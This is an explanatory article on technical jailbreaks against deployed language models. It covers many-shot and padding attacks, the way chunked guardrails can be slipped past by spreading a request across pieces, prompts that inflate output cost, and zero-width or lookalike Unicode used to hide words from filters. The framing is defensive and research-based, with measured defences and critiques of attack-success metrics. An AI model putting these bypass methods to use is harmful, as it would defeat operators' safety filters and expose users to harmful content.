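# Token stuffing, Unicode and encoding tricks, and logit-level attacks on deployed language models

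## How a deployed language model reads text and chooses words

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes a passage, gives a probability to every unit of text that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and often add separate filters. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its training should make it refuse.

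Many jailbreaks rely on persuasion, such as asking the model to play a character who has no rules. A more technical group relies on the form of the input or the settings of the interface. Token stuffing fills the model's input with very long material. Unicode and encoding tricks write a request in characters or codes that people seldom use. Logit-level attacks target the numerical scores from which the model picks its next word. All three depend on how the system turns a typed message into a displayed answer, which can be shown with a harmless question to a chatbot, such as "Where do young owls sleep?"

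### From characters to tokens

A neural network does arithmetic, so software must first convert the question to numbers. The Unicode standard assigns a number, called a code point, to each character of nearly every writing system. The W that opens the question is U+0057, and the whole question has 26 code points, counting the spaces. Software stores these as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, each character of this question takes one byte, while é takes two and an owl emoji takes four. Characters that look the same on a screen can have different code points, as the Latin a and the Cyrillic а do. Normalisation, which rewrites text in a standard form, removes some of these differences, but not the one between these two letters.

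A program called the tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Each token has a number in the tokeniser's vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a list of values, and the network computes with those values.

Most tokenisers get their vocabulary by counting. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted a data-compression method called byte pair encoding for this purpose. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. In the paper's toy example, the text consists of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The procedure learns to join "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w", and also learns "er" as a word ending. The tokeniser can then split the unseen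 word "lower" into "low" and "er".

A common word therefore tends to become one token, while a misspelling of it is usually split into several. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives an example that fits the owl question, in which the tokeniser encodes "young" as a single token but splits the typo "youneg" into "you" and "neg". A human reader barely notices the typo, but the model receives two tokens that each have other uses.

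Models can often recover a word that has been split into pieces or misspelled. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) randomly split single-token words into pieces and examined how Llama2-7B, a small open model, represented them internally. For 93.2% of the words, at least one layer held a representation whose closest match in the vocabulary was the original word. When they introduced typos instead, the figure was 66%. This tolerance helps models understand text with accidental typos, but a model may also understand a request that someone has deliberately garbled.

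Tokenisers differ considerably between models. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared fourteen of them, with vocabularies from 259 entries to more than 256,000. GPT-4's tokeniser breaks long numbers into groups of three digits, so 1337 becomes "133" and "7", while others split off every digit. Some keep all 256 bytes in the vocabulary as a fallback, so they can represent any Unicode character, though a rare one can take several tokens. The team trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokeniser and gave them easy questions in altered spellings. All of them had trouble with Unicode styling, such as letters inside circles. These models are small, but the pattern held at the other sizes the team tried.

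### The template and the first filter

Before the model gets the question, the operator's software wraps it in a chat template. *Chat templates*, from Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used software library, explains that a conversation is still one sequence of tokens. The template marks each speaker with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for structure.

OpenAI (2025) documents one such template, called harmony, for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Harmony puts a token that opens the message, the word "user", and a token that separates this header from the content before the owl question, and a token that closes the message after it. The template then opens a second message with the role "assistant" and leaves it unfinished, and the model answers by continuing it. Hugging Face warns that if a template omits this opening, some models continue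 the user's message instead of replying to it.

Other messages usually precede the user's question. The developer of an application can give instructions that the user never sees, commonly called the system prompt, and software tools can add their results. OpenAI ranks the roles in case their messages conflict, with the system message first, then the developer, the user, the assistant and finally the tools. The model has learned this ranking, and no separate mechanism enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that the model doesn't distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token. A database can keep commands separate from the values that people type into it, but a language model can't, and David C doubts that it ever will.

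Many operators also send the question to a guardrail, a separate filter that is usually a smaller model. *SelfGrader* (2026), a proposal for one such filter, describes the usual arrangement. The guardrail gives the question a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system returns a fixed safe message and never calls the main model. Otherwise it forwards the question unchanged. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions.

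A guardrail model processes the user's prompt separately from the main model. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on filtering encrypted prompts, describes this formally for Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model from Meta. The prompt goes into two templates, one of which adds instructions for judging safety. Each resulting text then passes through its own token table and model weights, so the guardrail and the main model can form quite different internal representations of the same characters.

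### Scores, probabilities and the draw

For each position in the answer, the main model produces a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the answer so far runs "Young owls sleep in", and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "trees" with a logit of 5, "barns" with 3 and "boots" with 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (they exceed 1 slightly because of rounding).

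The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, while adding 10 to the logit for "boots" alone makes that word the near-certain choice. Some services let customers make this kind of change through a setting called logit bias. Some also return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities. Here they are about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, with the same gaps of 2 as the logits, so anyone who receives them learns how far apart the logits are.

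The system then picks a token, either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax step. At a temperature of 2, the three probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so a random draw picks the least likely token more often. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. This repeats until the model produces a token that signals the end. Each word depends on the words before it, including the first words of the answer. Some interfaces let the customer write those first words (a prefill) and so influence the rest of the answer.

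Finally, the tokeniser turns the tokens back into characters. A second guardrail may check the finished answer, or parts of it as the model generates them, before the user sees anything.

### Safety training and guardrails

Developers first train a model on a very large and mixed body of text, then train it further on examples and human preferences so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. This later stage includes safety training, which builds protection into the model's weights. Guardrails are a separate protection that blocks inputs or outputs without changing the main model.

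A model and its guardrail fail in different ways. The model can refuse a request that the guardrail let through, and the guardrail can block a harmful answer that the model has written. The literature does not always separate the two. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides defences into prompt-level and model-level groups, and puts a second model that filters the output in the model-level group, alongside safety training. When judging an attack, it is more useful to identify which component failed, because the remedies have little in common. An operator can replace a filter without any retraining, but a gap in safety training needs new training or a filter that catches what the model misses.

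Jailbreaks also differ from prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions that someone has placed in material it reads, against the wishes of its user or operator. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that people were calling jailbreaks "prompt injection". In David C's example of injection, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application. No one in this example wants forbidden content, so safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous questions does not apply. The recruiter is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. The two can overlap. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts jailbreaks among the things injected text can carry, and it also uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where a user overrides the application's own instructions.

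### Four levels of access

An attacker's options depend mostly on their access. NIST distinguishes sending queries to a model, controlling resources that the model will read, and controlling the model itself. It adds that query access varies, since some services let the customer change the temperature, add a logit bias or see log probabilities. Splitting query access by whether the service offers any of these features gives four kinds of attacker.

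| Attacker | What they control | Token stuffing | Unicode and encoding tricks | Logit-level attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | The text of their own messages | Yes, up to the service's length limit | Yes | No |
| Author of content the model reads | A web page, email or document | Yes, if the system takes in the whole text | Yes | No |
| API customer | Usually the full prompt, including earlier turns, and some settings | Yes, up to the context window | Yes | Only through settings and outputs that the provider offers |
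| Holder of the weights | Everything, including the template and the sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes, without restriction |

An API here is the interface through which other software calls the model, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. An attacker who writes a web page is in some ways the weakest of these attackers, because they often never see the model's reply. But the model reads their text in a victim's session, with access to that session's tools and data.

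An API customer's level of access is the hardest to classify. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, classify logit-based attacks as "white-box" methods, which require access to the model's internals, and Yi and colleagues do the same. Yet a customer of a hosted service may get some of this access through ordinary settings. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may be less effective when an API exposes only text. The provider therefore largely determines how much logit-level attacks threaten its service.

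Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the operator's guardrails, change any logit, or retrain it not to refuse. Researchers like open-weight models for the same reason, and much of the published evidence comes from them. That evidence may not apply to a hosted service, which may have a different tokeniser, a different template, filters on input and output, length limits and no access to logits. Some of it does apply, since NIST notes that attackers can search for effective inputs on open-weight models and then use them against closed ones. An attack that works on downloaded weights is therefore a good reason to test the hosted service, but it doesn't show how often the attack will succeed there.

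### Why unusual input gets through

Most of these attacks work either because two parts of the system read the same input differently or because the input lies outside what safety training covered.

A guardrail can read a message differently from the main model because it has its own template, tokeniser and weights, and is often smaller. *Broken-Token* (2025), which proposes a detector for disguised prompts, starts from the observation that guardrails often fail to recognise a request in cipher that the main model can still interpret. The same mismatch can occur if a filter checks only part of a long message that the model reads in full, or if one component strips out characters that another keeps.

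The standard explanation for gaps in safety training is mismatched generalisation, a term from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns abilities, such as reading an unusual encoding, without learning to refuse harmful requests that use them. It then answers those requests as it would any other. *Jailbroken* used this idea, and a second about conflicts between following instructions and refusing, to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests.

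That is good evidence that the idea predicts where attacks will work, but weaker evidence about the cause, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data and had to infer what it lacked. The success rates are for models that their makers replaced long ago, but the advice that follows from the idea is less dated. Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms must be as capable as the model they protect, because otherwise an attacker can use any ability that the model has and the safety mechanisms lack.

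Logit-level attacks fit this account less well, because they can leave the request in plain words that safety training covers well and instead change how the system chooses its answer. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore splits mismatched generalisation in two, according to whether the unfamiliar element is in the input or arises while the model is generating its answer. A filter on the input can catch an odd-looking request, but it has little to detect when the request is ordinary and the interference comes later.

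### What an attack success rate measures

Studies of these attacks mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under the study's own definition of success. A judge, which may be a person, a list of telltale phrases or another language model, decides whether each answer counts as a success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) concluded that these rates often do not support the comparisons people draw from them.

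One reason is the number of tries allowed per request. Studies usually report the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked, and some count a request if any one of many tries succeeds. Huang and colleagues reported 89% on Llama 2 13B-chat for their own method, which varies the generation settings, and 31% for a rival called GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first figure allowed 392 answers per request and the second allowed one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under almost all settings, and repetition explained most of the apparent gain. They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no attack, drew 50 answers to each at a high temperature,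 and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88%, with a slightly different judge.

Some of those 160 requests were hardly harmful in the first place. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

Judges make mistakes too, and the mistakes need not cancel out. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

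where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right on 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates can still come out at 60% and 46%. That happens, for instance, if the judge recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures on one system, and recognises 76% and miscounts 16% on the other.

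This kind of error is a particular worry for attacks that use strange text, because a model may give a confused answer to garbled input and a judge may mistake that answer for compliance. Wei and colleagues guarded against this by sorting outcomes into refusals, answers on the topic of the original request, and unclear cases, which include answers from a model that did not understand the question. They did not grade the on-topic answers for accuracy.

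A guardrail's miss rate can be much higher than the attack success rate, because a disguised request that gets past the guardrail has passed only one stage. The model still has to understand the request and comply with it, and any output filter has to miss the result. *SelfGrader* therefore counts an attack as successful only if a judge finds the whole system's response harmful. Suppose a filter misses 40 of 100 disguised requests, the model refuses or misreads 30 of those, and an output filter stops 4 of the remaining 10 answers. The miss rate is 40% and the attack success rate is 6%, and a headline could accurately report either. Neither figure measures how much of that gap would remain under an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

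## Filling the context window with examples or padding

"Token stuffing" refers loosely to three problems. A very long input can weaken a model's refusals or get past a guardrail that reads only a small part of the input at a time. The term also covers prompts that make a model write far too much. Limiting input length is the most obvious defence, but it doesn't prevent excessive output, because the prompts that cause it can be short.

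### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with one more English word, the model will usually translate it. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it tends to improve with more examples.

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the harmful question they want answered. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on the leading models of 2023. On Claude 2.0 it failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. On a set of yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make every model tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, give the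 malign answers. The basic version needed API access, because consumer apps such as ChatGPT did not let users insert invented earlier turns.

The attack became practical when context windows grew. According to Anthropic's research summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some models could take a million or more by April 2024.

Anil and colleagues found that the attack's strength follows a power law:

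$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to a particular harmful answer after *n* examples, and 𝔼 is the average over many questions. Because of the minus sign, a lower value means the harmful answer is more likely. *C* sets the starting level, and the exponent α sets how quickly further examples help the attacker. *K* is a floor that the value approaches as *n* grows.

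Some invented numbers show why the difference between *C* and α matters. Let *C* be 6, α be 0.5 and *K* be 0. With one example the value is 6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.2%. With 16 examples it is 1.5, or 22%, and with 256 it is 0.375, or 69%. If further training doubles *C* to 12, an attack with one example has almost no chance of working, but the attacker can get back to 22% by using 64 examples instead of 16. If training instead brings α close to zero, the value stays near 6 however many examples the attacker adds.

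In the experiments, ordinary safety training changed *C* but left α almost unchanged, whether it used example answers or reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other models prefer. Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, with harmless replies as the target, and got the same result. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents (α), so they needed fewer examples. Harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, followed similar power laws. This suggests that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If so, it may be hard to remove the attack without damaging in-context learning.

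A higher *C* still has some value, because the attack fails if it needs more examples than the model's context window can hold. Anil and colleagues accepted that this might be enough for some deployed models, but they doubted it would last, since other changes to a prompt can lower *C* again.

Changing the prompt before the model received it worked better. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded on 61% of a set of requests involving deception. Adding examples of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced this only to 54%, while adding warning text before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. Anthropic describes the technique behind the 2% figure as "classification and modification" of the prompt, but the paper describes only the added warnings. The paper does not determine how much the warnings would reduce the model's usefulness on ordinary requests.

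The finding about fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, did not hold in every study. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply. They also tested having the operator strip the template's role markers from user text, so that an invented conversation no longer looks like real turns. An attacker can respond by making up substitute markers, and half of the attacks in the training set contained some. After this training, extra examples helped the attacker much less, and on some datasets not at all. When the prompt held 48 examples of an assistant insulting its user, judges found 3–4% of the original model's answers acceptable, against 97–100% for the retrained model. Ackerman and Panickssery think the substitute markers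 in the training data explain why their result differs from the earlier one.

The retrained model also refused fewer harmless requests, but judges who compared the two models' replies in long, ordinary conversations mostly preferred the original's. A bigger limitation is that the model was small, with a window of 8,192 tokens. On one dataset, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that harmful answers would return at about 256 examples, or roughly 32,000 tokens, which is four times that window but well within the windows of current models. They showed that training can change the exponent, but not that it would protect a large model with a very long window.

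More recent commercial models resist the original attack better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, measured success rates of about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 examples, compared with 63.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 256 examples, the rate was 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3.

Their defence adds a single harmful question and its refusal to the end of the prompt, after the user's own question. With this defence, the rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 stayed at about 2%. On Llama 3.1 8B, placing the refusal at the start of the prompt reduced success only from 63.5% to 58.0%, while placing it at the end reduced success to 4.2%. This difference may explain why the refusals that Anil and colleagues placed first did so little, while warnings on both sides of the prompt worked.

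Chen and colleagues interpret many-shot jailbreaking as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning. In two small models, they found that increasing the number of examples from one to 16 moved the internal representation of a fixed harmful question from the region of harmful prompts to that of harmless ones. Their interpretation is plausible but unproven, because the mathematical link to fine-tuning is an approximation that assumes small changes.

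The defence raised wrongful refusals by Llama 3.1 8B on one test only from 9.0% to 9.2%, and the extra text took about 0.05 seconds to process. But Chen and colleagues tested it against existing attacks, not against one designed to defeat it. The paper also gives the 63.5% figure for 32 examples in the main table but for 64 in the text. The large gap between the defended and undefended models is more reliable than the exact rates.

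### Separating length from content

If the model learns from harmful examples, their number and content should matter. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama and Qwen models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt had an instruction, then a long stretch of material, then a harmful question. They chose 50 questions that the models refused when asked directly, and ran each experiment five times with the examples in a different order each time.

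To separate the effect of total length from that of the number of examples, the researchers filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. The attack's success depended mainly on total length. The topic of the examples made little difference, since harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better in some models. Even meaningless text had a similar effect. In many of the tests, success rose early, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, rather than rising steadily as a power law would predict.

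These results suggest that a long context makes models less able to resist a malicious instruction already in the prompt, not that length alone defeats safety training. Kim and colleagues kept a malicious instruction at the start of the prompt in all of these comparisons. When they used a harmless instruction in their first experiment, the models largely resisted, although their resistance weakened somewhat near the maximum length.

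The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Anil and colleagues mostly measured the probability of harmful answers and used new examples written by a model without harmlessness training. Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks and took their examples from public datasets, which the models may have seen before.

One comparison by Kim and colleagues suggests that both accounts are partly right. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as in-context learning predicts. In the finished model, harmful examples worked less well than they had in the base model, and harmless ones worked better. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking. Perhaps that training countered the published attack but not other effects of length, though Kim and colleagues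 did not test this explanation directly.

These results show a limit of content filters, which can screen for invented conversations full of harmful answers but have nothing to detect when the padding is harmless. A length limit works against both attacks, but it hinders anyone who needs the model to read a long contract or a large body of code.

Studies of newer models have had mixed results. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Their performance had dropped sharply by the time the context reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models with windows of more than a million. Refusal rates changed unpredictably with context length, and for some models they rose. The paper therefore questions whether refusal rates are a good measure of safety, at least when the cause of the refusals is unknown.

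Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They placed 100 harmful requests in text from books and ended each prompt with a neutral question about the material. A judge model rated the answers, and any answer short of full compliance counted as safe. When the request was stated plainly, the average safe rate was 100% without padding and 95% with 64,000 tokens of context. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%. Padding alone reduced safety only slightly for most of these models, which fits Kim and colleagues' results with a harmless instruction.

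The average safe rate was much lower when the models had to infer the request from scattered pieces: 55% without padding and 42% at 64,000 tokens. Most of the drop came from splitting the request, which a later section covers, and the longer context lowered the rate further.

### A guardrail that reads in pieces

A long input causes a different problem for a guardrail, which often has a much smaller window than the model it protects. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.1, which accepts 400,000 tokens, with Meta's filter Llama Prompt Guard 2, which reads 512. Operators choose small filters because they must check every request quickly and cheaply.

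A filter of this kind can still process a long prompt by cutting it into pieces. It gives each piece a risk score between 0 and 1, and the system then combines the scores, commonly by taking the highest:

$$S_{\max} = \max_i s_i$$

where *sᵢ* is the score of piece *i*. The threshold for blocking is often 0.5. Taking the highest score looks cautious, since one suspicious piece is enough to block the whole prompt. But it assumes that at least one piece will look suspicious by itself.

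Suppose a museum uses such a filter to find letters about owls. The filter splits a 2,048-token letter into four pieces. The first mentions a bird that hunts at night (scored 0.32), the second a head that turns almost all the way round (0.36), the third a pellet full of mouse bones (0.34), and the fourth train times (0.04). The highest score is 0.36, so the filter classifies the letter as unrelated to owls, although anyone who read all of it would see that it describes one. Averaging the scores would work even less well, giving about 0.27.

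Some systems use overlapping pieces, for example by starting a new one every 256 tokens. This helps when a boundary cuts a clue in half, but it doesn't help with the owl letter if its clues are all more than 512 tokens apart, because then no piece contains two of them.

Zhou and colleagues tested how often this weakness lets malicious prompts through. For each guardrail, they took short prompts that it flagged, turned them into long inputs, and counted how many passed under the highest-score rule. The table shows the lowest and highest pass rates across three forms of long input, all at a setting that generally favoured the attacker.

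| Guardrail | What it detects | Prompts flagged when short | Share missed when long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa-v3 detector | Prompt injection | 1,311 | 0–92.3% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Prompt injection | 890 | 9–100% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt injection | 1,266 | 50–100% |
| IBM's Granite Guardian HAP-125M | Toxic language | 1,510 | 100% |

The DeBERTa detector caught everything in two of the three forms and missed almost everything in the other, so a single headline figure could mislead. The Granite result is for a small toxicity classifier with 125 million parameters and may not apply to every guardrail IBM sells under the Granite name. Still, it suggests that the weakness is not specific to prompt-injection filters.

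The starting prompts are another reason for caution. Zhou and colleagues began with 5,000 for each injection detector and kept only the 18–26% that it flagged consistently. The detectors therefore let most of the set through even at normal length. Some of the prompts were barely malicious, such as one that asked for homework answers.

### What the main model did with the missed prompts

Zhou and colleagues also gave 200 prompts that had got past a filter to Gemini 3 Pro, which detected the malicious intent in all of them. The long inputs hid the request from the filter, but not from a capable model that read the whole text.

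The compliant answers came from Qwen2.5-14B and Dolphin 2.9.3, which Zhou and colleagues describe as weakly aligned and uncensored. They sent these models a selection of the prompts and present six cases in which at least one of the two cooperated. Some of the answers were of little use. One prompt asked for a story about a person who prescribes antibiotics for themselves, but the excerpt from Dolphin's answer is about copyright law. The experiments are strong evidence that the guardrails failed, but they provide no evidence that the whole attack works on a system whose main model has solid safety training.

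They also don't show that such a model would refuse. Zhou and colleagues counted intent as recognised if Gemini 3 Pro either refused the specific request or restated it coherently, so the figure of 200 is not a count of refusals. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, the same model gave safe answers only 11–17% of the time when it had to piece a request together from 64,000 tokens. The two studies used different inputs, but the second result gives reason not to rely on the main model to stop whatever the filter misses. Other models did better on that test, and GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 75–82% of the time.

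Losing track of the pieces does not fully explain the models' unsafe responses. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, harmless requests in the same scattered form, and at 64,000 tokens it reconstructed 95–100% of them. Its safe rate on the harmful versions was 40–53%. At the same length, more reasoning before the answer raised the safe rate of the larger GPT-oss-120b from 12% with low reasoning effort to 40% with medium and 63% with high.

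### Closing the gap between the filter and the model

The strictest remedy is to give the main model only as much text as the guardrail can process at once. Zhou and colleagues note that this offers a strong guarantee but reduces the model's usable context window to the size of the guardrail's. With a 512-token filter, a model that accepts 400,000 tokens could process little more than a page. This limit may suit a chatbot that answers short questions, but not a service that summarises documents.

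A filter with a window long enough to read the whole input avoids this loss, because clues are no longer split between pieces. However, it costs more to run and may still not understand everything it reads. Fu and colleagues examined the reasoning of GPT-oss-20b on requests scattered through 16,000 tokens of text. With low reasoning effort, it failed to recognise that the combined request was harmful in 72.7% of its responses, compared with 13.0% with high effort. GPT-oss-20b was the main model in this test, not a filter, but a fast filter that does little reasoning could plausibly fail in the same way. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that safety mechanisms need to be as capable as the model they protect.

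Another option is to keep the small filter and combine its scores differently. Zhou and colleagues propose a rule that first subtracts a background level θ, which represents the score that harmless text can reach:

$$e_i = \max(0,\; s_i - \theta)$$

The rule then looks for runs of at least two neighbouring pieces that score above the background, and adds up how far each score exceeds it. If the total for any run reaches 0.5, the system blocks the prompt. In the owl letter, where the background is 0.10, the first three pieces exceed it by 0.22, 0.26 and 0.24. The total is 0.72, so the filter now detects the letter.

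The published evidence for this rule is limited. Zhou and colleagues used 2,000 harmless inputs to set the background at 0.1093, and demonstrated the rule on one attack. Three neighbouring pieces scored 0.3184, 0.3218 and 0.3157, all below the threshold, and the rule combined them into a total of 0.628. A detection rate can't be estimated from one success, and Zhou and colleagues leave open how well the rule would work against an adaptive attack.

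It could also produce false alarms on long documents. For example, an article about bird migration might fill eight pieces, each with a score of 0.17. No piece looks much like a text about owls, but the eight excesses of 0.07 add up to 0.56, so the filter flags the article. Longer documents are more likely to reach such a total. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very long harmless inputs may need a different calibration. They also suggest joining the most suspicious pieces and scanning them again together. The filter could then check whether the pieces form a request, instead of only adding up weak signals, but they did not test this.

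Checking the output avoids the problem of the long input, because a useful answer has to bring the harmful content together however widely the attacker scatters the request. The results from Fu and colleagues' judge are somewhat encouraging, since three other judge models agreed closely with its ratings. But that judge had the original harmful request for comparison, which an output filter in a real service would not have. A filter that reads long answers in 512-token pieces would also reintroduce the original weakness. The section on combined defences covers some newer classifiers that judge the input and output together.

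### Long outputs and their cost

The third problem is that an attacker can run up an operator's bill or tie up its hardware without getting the model to say anything forbidden. Operators often pay for computing by the token, and a long answer occupies hardware that other users are waiting for.

In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) measured how easily ordinary text leads to excessive output. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with nine types of prompt, such as requests for a list with a huge number of items, a whole book word for word, or a story with no end. They ran 100 prompts of each type four times each, with a limit of 5,000 tokens per answer. They calculated the share of answers that passed 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and compared the results with those for ordinary questions from a public collection of conversations.

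All nine models wrote much longer answers to the test prompts than to the ordinary questions, whose answers rarely passed any of the three length marks. Prompts that specified an extreme length were among the most likely to produce answers that reached the limit. For most models, repeating a prompt that had produced a very long answer produced another one.

Refusals gave limited protection because some models declined the task but still wrote thousands of tokens. For instance, some apologised that the full version would take too long, then wrote a shortened version that was still very long.

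Feiglin and colleagues tested a defence in which every prompt included an added sentence asking for a concise and precise answer. It shortened answers for most models and prompt types, but it did not stop the worst cases. It also made answers to ordinary questions less complete in eight of the nine models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average answer fell from 647 tokens to 51, and the share of questions that it answered fully fell from 93.2% to 54.8%. The exception was GPT-5, whose answers became about 30% shorter with no loss of quality.

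A fixed cap on output is more dependable, because the software stops the answer even if the model would have continued. Feiglin and colleagues did not test caps as a defence, since every experiment already had the 5,000-token limit and they assumed that an attacker could not remove it. Their figures still help in choosing a cap, since Claude Sonnet's answers to ordinary questions averaged 310 tokens, about one-sixteenth of that limit. A customer-service bot could work with a much lower cap, but a service that writes reports could not, and any cap will cut some legitimate answers short.

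Attackers can run up costs without forcing a very long answer, because reasoning models can generate many tokens before they write anything visible. Feiglin and colleagues describe earlier work on an attack called OverThink, which placed decoy problems in material that a model retrieved, such as a web page. It slowed models down by a factor of 18 on one set of questions and 46 on another. A token cap would limit this attack only if it counted the reasoning as well as the answer. Special tokens in a prompt can also crash some servers outright, a separate fault covered in the section on token boundaries.

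## Invisible and lookalike Unicode characters

Some Unicode characters take up no space on a screen, and some letters look alike but have different code points, so the text a filter processes can differ from what a person sees. Attackers use these characters to garble a word so that a filter no longer recognises it, or to write a hidden message that a model may be able to read. The evidence that these characters get past filters is strong. The evidence that they control capable models is weaker, because the models tested rarely followed hidden text without help. Cleaning the text works well in tests, but every method damages some legitimate text or misses some tricks.

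### Five families of characters

All of these characters have ordinary uses. A zero-width non-joiner keeps two letters from joining, which Persian spelling requires in many words. A zero-width joiner combines emoji of individual people into a family emoji. Tag characters began as invisible labels for the language of a text. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that they now spell out the region in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. Variation selectors choose between versions of the character before them, such as a heart drawn as a plain symbol or as a red emoji. Direction controls help writers mix Arabic or Hebrew, which run from right to left, with English. Lookalikes are mostly normal letters from other alphabets.

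| Family | What a person sees | What the tokeniser receives | What a filter may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | Nothing, in most text | Extra code points, often inside a word | A familiar word that they have split |
| Tag characters | Nothing, except in a flag | Extra code points that correspond to ordinary letters | A whole hidden message |
| Variation selectors | Usually only the character before them | Extra code points after a visible character | Text hidden behind an emoji |
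| Direction controls | Text in its displayed order | Text in its stored order, plus the controls | Words or numbers stored in a different order |
| Lookalikes | A familiar word | Different code points, and often more tokens | A familiar word in an unfamiliar spelling |

If someone puts a zero-width space after the "w" in "owl", a person still reads "owl", but the tokeniser receives four code points instead of three and usually has to split the word into pieces, as it would with a typo. A filter that searches for "owl" finds no match, and a filter model trained on ordinary spelling may not recognise the pieces. Replacing the "o" with a Cyrillic "о" has much the same effect. The next section covers TokenBreak, which changes the tokens using ordinary letters.

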